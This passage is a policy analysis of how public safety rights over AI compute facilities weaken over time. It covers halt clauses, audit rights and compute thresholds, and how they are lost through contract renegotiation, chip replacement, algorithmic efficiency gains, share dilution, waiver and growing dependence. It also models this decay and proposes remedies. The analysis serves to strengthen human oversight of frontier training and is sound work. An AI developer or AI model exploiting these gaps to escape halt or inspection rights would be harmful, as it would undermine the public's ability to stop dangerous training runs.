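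The parties renegotiated 281 of the 942 contracts, or 30 per cent. Excluding telecommunications, where governments mostly sold the companies outright, the share was 41.5 per cent. It was 55 per cent in transport and 74 per cent in water, but only about 10 per cent in electricity. Guasch attributes the low figure for electricity partly to competition, because an operator has less bargaining power when the government can turn to another operator.

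These renegotiations came an average of 2.2 years after award, in contracts meant to run for 15 to 30 years. Operators alone requested 61 per cent of them and governments alone 26 per cent, and the new terms usually favoured the operators. The operator's investment obligations were delayed in 69 per cent of cases and brought forward in 18 per cent. Prices rose in 62 per cent of cases and fell in 19 per cent.

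Like an investment obligation, a duty to pause training for safety tests costs the operator money and mainly benefits people who take no part in the negotiations. The operator would have an obvious reason to ask the government to drop it.

Guasch also found that renegotiation was more likely when the state had helped finance the project, perhaps because a government already a partner is easier to bargain with. Having a local operator raised the probability by 10 to 20 percentage points. Both findings are discouraging for co-funded compute, which governments often support to build up domestic firms.

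Weak institutions can't fully explain the pattern, because Chile has one of the better-regarded programmes in the region and still renegotiates often. *When and How to Use Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*, by Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, reports that by 2006 the parties had renegotiated 47 of the 50 concessions that Chile's public works ministry had awarded since 1992. A quarter of all the money invested had come through renegotiation.

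The same economists suggest a political motive in *Renegotiation in Public-Private Partnerships* (2014). A minister who wants a new road before an election normally needs parliament to approve the spending. If the operator builds the road in return for higher tolls or a longer contract, the cost doesn't appear in the budget, and later governments lose the income. Their data on road concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru fit this account. More than half of the renegotiations took place during construction, before conditions could have changed much. The two sides settled 83 per cent of the Chilean cases by agreement, 98 per cent of the Colombian ones and every one in Peru. In Chile, nine out of ten cases left some of the cost to future governments.

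A halt right is easy to trade away for the same reason. A ministry that wants free computing time for its universities this year could get it by relaxing a safety clause, which costs the treasury nothing. A later government would discover that its halt right had been weakened when it needed to stop a run.

Newer figures are somewhat better. The Global Infrastructure Hub, a body set up by the G20 countries, studied 146 projects that secured their financing between 2005 and 2015 and found that the parties had renegotiated 48 of them. Many of the projects were still young, and by the tenth year the share was 45 per cent. Renegotiation came after an average of 3.6 years, and governments started it as often as companies did. According to the World Bank's *Enhancing Government Effectiveness and Transparency*, the rate was 58 per cent in Latin America, 28 per cent in Europe and 12 per cent in East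 Asia, although the East Asian figure rests on only 17 projects. None of these studies counts safety terms separately, so the rates don't measure how often renegotiation weakens a contract's protections.

### New chips and outdated thresholds

A public right can also lose its value without any change to the contract. A right attached to particular machines ends when the operator replaces them, and the public's interest in grant-funded equipment may end this way. The European gigafactory plans limit public ownership or purchases to about five years.

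Accelerators can physically last longer than that. Software engineering blogger Sean Goedecke has collected examples, including a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020. But operators with a fixed power supply have a reason to replace working chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that each generation does more computation per watt, so the electricity an old chip uses could earn several times as much if it powered a new one.

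Old chips that stay in place tend to move to less demanding work, such as running finished models for customers. Epoch AI therefore measures a chip's "frontier lifespan", the time from its release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training computation. After that, the government's right to halt work on the chips still exists, but it no longer covers the training runs that worried the government.

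The facility as a whole can fall behind in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold each year. The facility with 75,000 accelerators needs 39 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A run five times as large would take more than six months, and a run 25 times as large would take more than two and a half years. Unless the facility expands or gets new chips, a frontier developer will have to train elsewhere within a year or two.

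Smaller runs meanwhile become more dangerous, because developers keep getting the same ability from less computation. If a contract lets officials inspect only runs above 10²⁶ operations, models as capable as those it was meant to cover will gradually become trainable below that threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of e each year, a run that needs C operations today will need C/eᵗ after t years. The table applies this formula to the 39-day run.

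| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time at the example facility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.3 hours |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 56 minutes |

The safety report cites a 2024 study's range of 2× to 6× a year. Epoch AI considers several times a year likely and 10× or more possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, about 60×. Three years at that rate would shorten the run to 15 seconds, which is hard to believe and shows how risky it is to extrapolate from a short period. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that estimates disagreed more about this rate than about any other input to a model of AI research, by a factor of about ten.

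Part of the disagreement is about what causes the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the improvement it measured to the transformer, a new model design, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. If most progress is like this, a developer working below a threshold gains less than the table implies.

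*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that extra computation has driven most progress at the frontier, but that better techniques have had their largest effects below it, where a run would have to be to escape a compute threshold. It also finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability. A single threshold may therefore already be far too high for the most efficient developer when the parties sign the contract.

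As the largest runs grow, runs of 10²⁶ operations will become ordinary. If the reporting threshold stays at that level, officials will receive more notices about routine models, while small, efficient runs will go unreported.

### Dilution

A public shareholder loses influence whenever the company sells new shares to other people. Its new percentage is

new share = old share × V / (V + N),

where V is the value of the company just before the sale and N is the money that others pay for new shares.

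In Korea's National AI Computing Center, the public side holds ₩116 billion of the ₩400 billion in share capital, or 29 per cent. If other investors add another ₩400 billion at the original share price, the public stake falls to 14.5 per cent (116/800), even though the public side has sold no shares.

The amount of dilution depends heavily on the sale price. The public share would fall only to 19.3 per cent if the company had doubled in value before the sale, but to 9.7 per cent if it had lost half its value. A company in difficulty therefore dilutes its shareholders most, and it also has the strongest reason to save money on safety.

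The centre still needs ₩2.1 trillion to complete its ₩2.5 trillion budget. Lenders will probably provide much of that, and debt doesn't dilute shareholders. But if the whole amount came from new ordinary shares at the original price, the public side would hold 4.6 per cent of the shares. It could still inspect the accounting books, but its stake would be far too small to block a special resolution.

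### Waiver, disuse and dependence

Governments sometimes deliberately give up their rights, and a right that depends on one administration's policy may not outlast that administration. The United States removed most of the conditions on Intel's subsidy when it took shares in the company, and President Trump revoked the Biden order on federal AI sites before it had been tested in a lease.

Perhaps more often, officials weaken a right by not enforcing it. They allow one run to continue after a late test because the developer is cooperative and the delay would be expensive, then make the same exception the following year. Eventually the developer can argue that the government has accepted late tests. Lawyers usually guard against this with a no-waiver clause, which lets the government overlook one breach without losing its right to act on the next. But the clause can't make anyone expect officials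 to use that right.

Those expectations can collapse quickly. A developer might think it equally likely that officials are serious, and would halt a run in four out of five clear breaches, or that they would never halt one. After officials ignore one clear breach, the developer should put the chance that they are serious at 17 per cent, and after a second, below 4 per cent. No agency exercised march-in rights in more than four decades, which suggests that a public body can lose credibility in this way without ever choosing to.

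Guasch found that renegotiation was three to five percentage points more likely in the years just after a national election, a much smaller effect than that of having a regulator. The Global Infrastructure Hub also lists new administrations with different policies among the reasons governments reopen contracts.

Dependence on AI may be the hardest of these problems to reverse. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the visible downsides of restraining it grow, even if the risks of continuing are larger. He rates this dependence as difficult to reverse. He also expects AI companies to gain political influence and lobby against restraint, but he considers that problem reversible.

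In the earlier example, a thirty-day pause that cost €200 million was worthwhile if there was at least a 2 per cent chance of €10 billion in harm. If hospitals and tax offices later rely on the same facility, and a pause would also disrupt €300 million worth of their work, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. Officials will then tolerate more danger before ordering a pause, even though the contract has not changed.

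Much of this is avoidable, because stopping a training run doesn't require anyone to switch off the models that hospitals already use. Barnett recommends that a system of restraint let people keep running existing models, partly to make restraint politically easier. At a co-funded facility, the operator could keep public services on separate racks, with their own network and scheduling software. It should do this before the services start running there, since moving them later would disrupt them.

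### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon's well-known theory of what he called the obsolescing bargain, described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), predicts that governments gain bargaining power over the multinational companies they host as time passes. Before a company builds a mine, it can take its money elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it. The government then raises taxes and adds conditions, and the company accepts them because leaving would cost more.

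This is hold-up by the government, and it seems to help safety rights. A ministry that obtained a weak halt clause could ask for a better one after the private partners had spent their €3.5 billion.

The evidence varies by industry. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He accepted that power shifts to governments in mining and oil, but he didn't find the same built-in shift in manufacturing. He concluded that where technology keeps changing and companies integrate their operations worldwide, they lose bargaining power very slowly and may even gain it. A host government that pressed too hard would risk losing the next generation of products.

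An AI facility combines the two cases. Like a mine, the building and the power connection can't be moved. The accelerators can, and they need replacing every few years. Suppose the private partners paid €3.1 billion for the hardware and could recover half its book value by selling or moving it. If the government shut them out on opening day, they would lose €1.55 billion. After four years, with a fifth of the book value left, they would lose only €310 million. If they then replaced it with another €3.1 billion of hardware, they would again stand to lose €1.55 billion.

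Each time the company replaces its chips, the two sides therefore bargain again. Just before a purchase, the company can threaten to put the new machines in another country, but just after it, the company again has a great deal to lose. The government's leverage before the purchase depends on what else the company needs from it. If the site has a large power connection that would take years to obtain elsewhere, or the lease requires public consent for an upgrade, the government can ask for stronger safety terms in return. If the government offers only floor space, the company will probably ask for weaker terms.

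Latin America's concessions are a further warning against relying on Vernon's theory. *When and How to Use Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure* concludes that in practice the private partner seems to have benefited most, even though roads and water pipes are almost impossible to move, which should have given governments the stronger bargaining position. Governments needed the service to continue, and the operators knew it. A government might have more success with a safety clause than with prices, because a company can accept a halt right that it never expects anyone to use. But it would be unwise to sign a weak clause in the hope of improving it later.

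### A model of decay over eight years

A simple model can combine these causes:

effective reach = share of the developer's computing that the right covers × chance that the right still exists × chance that officials would use it.

The result roughly measures how much of a developer's computing the government could actually stop if it had good reason to. The inputs below are partly guesses, so the comparisons between them matter more than their individual values.

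Every arrangement starts with the same halt clause, which covers everything the developer does at the facility. When the facility opens, the developer does half of its computing there, and its total computing then grows by 50% each year. This growth rate favors the government, since Epoch AI found that computing capacity recently grew 2.6 times in a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on computing capacity at four times a year. After five years, the operator installs new machines that quadruple the facility's capacity.

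For the concession and the purchase contract, the right has a 6 per cent chance of disappearing each year. This matches the Global Infrastructure Hub's figure of a 45 per cent renegotiation rate by the tenth year and assumes that every renegotiation removes the halt clause, which is pessimistic. For the grant and the stake, the chance is 10 per cent a year, because an agency can relax grant conditions without the operator's consent and other investors can dilute a shareholder's stake. In all four cases, the chance that officials would use the right falls by a tenth of its value each year, as more customers come to depend on the facility.

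| | Grant | Concession | Purchase contract | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | | |
| Right covers the new machines | No | Yes | No, the contract has ended | Yes |
| Yearly chance of losing the right | 10% | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Chance of use at opening | 30% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| **Effective reach** | | | | |
| At opening | 15% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| After 2 years | 4.4% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 5.8% |
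| After 4 years | 1.3% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| After 6 years | 0 | 3.9% | 0 | 2.0% |
| After 8 years | 0 | 1.2% | 0 | 0.6% |

The grant starts with the least reach because officials have little money left to withhold once construction is over. The stake starts below the concession because a halt costs a public shareholder money. But all four lose more than two-thirds of their reach within two years. The new machines restore some of it for the concession and the stake, while the other two end too early to benefit.

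For the concession, reach after eight years is 1.2 per cent. The facility's shrinking share of the developer's computing reduces it the most. If the facility kept pace with the developer's growth, so that it still did half of the developer's computing, reach would be 7.9 per cent. Holding each of the other factors steady separately has a smaller effect. Reach would be 2.0 per cent if the right were certain to survive, and 2.9 per cent if officials remained as willing to use it as on the first day. If the developer's computing grew by a factor of 2.6 a year instead of 1.5, reach would be about 0.015 per cent.

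A halt clause can remain in force at a facility that no longer matters to the developer. In this model, that is a larger risk than losing the clause in a renegotiation or after a change of government, which is what a lawyer drafting it would naturally worry about.

The model assumes that danger is spread evenly over a developer's computing, which is a serious weakness because one large run may matter more than everything else the company does. After eight years, the concession's effective reach over the training of the developer's most dangerous AI model would be about 16 per cent if the training took place at the facility and zero if it took place elsewhere. The multiplication also assumes that the three factors are independent, but a government hostile to AI regulation would probably both weaken the clause and refuse to use what remained.

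### Slowing the decay

Coverage falls fastest, so the most valuable remedy is an agreement that binds the developer at every site. The promise described earlier, not to continue a suspected model anywhere during a pause, covers only runs that start at the facility. If the developer also agreed to testing and pauses for its largest runs at any site, coverage would stay at 100 per cent, and the concession's reach after eight years would rise from 1.2 to about 16 per cent. Few developers would accept that in return for part of the cost of one building, so a government would have to offer something of lasting value, such as scarce electricity or a large public contract.

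**Renewal at each upgrade.** The contract can attach the rights to the site and to "any accelerators installed there", so that they pass to new machines automatically. It should avoid requiring the parties to agree on the rights again at each upgrade, because every negotiation gives the operator a chance to remove them. It can instead forbid the operator from installing new hardware while in breach of a safety term.

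Operators may replace a few racks each month instead of everything at once, so a clause that applies to "a major upgrade" might never take effect. The parties could set a cumulative threshold, for example by updating the safety terms whenever new machines have added a quarter to the original capacity.

**Payment in stages.** Spreading a grant over the facility's life leaves the government with money to withhold, but partners value later payments less. At the 8 per cent return assumed earlier, eight equal yearly instalments of the €1 billion would be worth about €720 million to them when the facility opened. Staged payment also does not affect coverage. It makes most sense when the next instalment helps pay for new chips.

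The standard protection against dilution is a right to buy enough new shares to keep the same percentage. Using that right in the Korean example would cost another ₩116 billion, which a finance ministry might refuse to pay. British law gives existing shareholders a similar right to buy most new shares sold for cash, but they can usually set it aside by special resolution. A public shareholder can block that resolution if it holds more than 25 per cent of the votes, but otherwise it needs a separate agreement to secure the right.

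Another common term gives an early investor extra shares if the company later sells new ones at a lower price. This protects the investment's value better than it protects control. For safety purposes, it is simpler to put the important rights in the shareholders' agreement and have them last as long as the public side holds at least one share.

**Indexed thresholds.** The contract could lower its threshold automatically each year, but nobody knows the right rate. If the threshold is set to fall by a factor of three each year and efficiency actually improves by a factor of ten, the threshold will be about 37 times too high after three years. A safety institute could instead reset the threshold annually, based on the smallest training run known to have produced the ability that worries officials.

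A rule based on the share of the facility's machines a job uses, such as a third of them for a week, is easier to check, but its threshold rises with each expansion when it should fall. At the example facility, the rule would apply from about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. After an upgrade that quadrupled capacity, it would apply only from four times that number, although a given number of operations would by then produce a more capable model.

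Lower thresholds also cover more work that is harmless, so a small run should trigger only a notice and perhaps a short test. The contract should reserve automatic pauses for runs that fail the test.

Chile changed its law in 2010 so that an expert panel gives an opinion on large contract changes. The government must also put any additional work out to tender, and the existing operator can't bid for it. *When and How to Use Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure* reports that highway renegotiation during construction fell from 26.1 per cent of the original investment to 0.7 per cent. The panel may not account for the whole drop, because only 15 highway contracts came after the reform and Chile had begun regularly using a more flexible kind of contract in 2007.

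A compute contract could adopt the idea by making any change to an audit, halt or restriction right invalid until an independent panel had reviewed it and the government had published it with the reasons for it. The same rule should apply to waivers. The operator could keep prices and technical details confidential, but a minister could no longer give up a safety right in private. Guasch suggests charging operators a substantial fee for each request to renegotiate and refunding it if the request succeeds, which would discourage speculative requests.

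Chile's flexible contracts have no fixed end date. Companies bid the total income they need, in today's money, and the contract ends when they have collected it. If the government wants to take the asset back earlier, the agreed buy-out price is roughly what the company has yet to collect, minus the running costs it no longer has to cover.

California had not agreed on such a price when a private company opened toll lanes on State Route 91 in 1995. The company's contract barred the state from widening the crowded free lanes beside them. The local transport authority bought the toll lanes, which had cost $130 million, for $207.5 million in 2003 after years of negotiation. The talks took that long largely because nobody could agree on the value of the tolls the company would lose.

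If the compute company had bid €6 billion and collected €4 billion, the government would know that ending the contract would cost a little under €2 billion. That cost would fall each year, so the government's threat to end the contract would become more credible as its other leverage faded. The method suits a facility with steady rents better than one whose chips might stop attracting customers before the company has collected the amount it bid, because the contract could then continue with obsolete machines.

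**Backing by statute.** In Guasch's data, the parties renegotiated 40 per cent of concessions when only the contract contained the regulatory rules, 28 per cent when the rules were in a decree and 17 per cent when they were in a law. These are raw comparisons, and sectors with good laws may have differed in other ways. The rate was also 17 per cent where a regulator existed, compared with 61 per cent where there was none. After adjusting for other factors, Guasch still found that having a regulator lowered the probability of renegotiation by 20 to 40 percentage points. *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* names Peru, Chile, Colombia and Mexico as countries that improved their rules through legislation between 2008 and 2012.

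A law on compute could require audit and halt rights at every publicly funded facility without specifying the technical terms. It could also forbid ministers from waiving those rights without telling parliament, and give a safety institute the budget and staff to use them. A later parliament could repeal such a law, but only openly, and a minister couldn't repeal it as part of a bargain with one operator. Applying the same duties to every large developer in the country would also solve the problem of coverage within the country.
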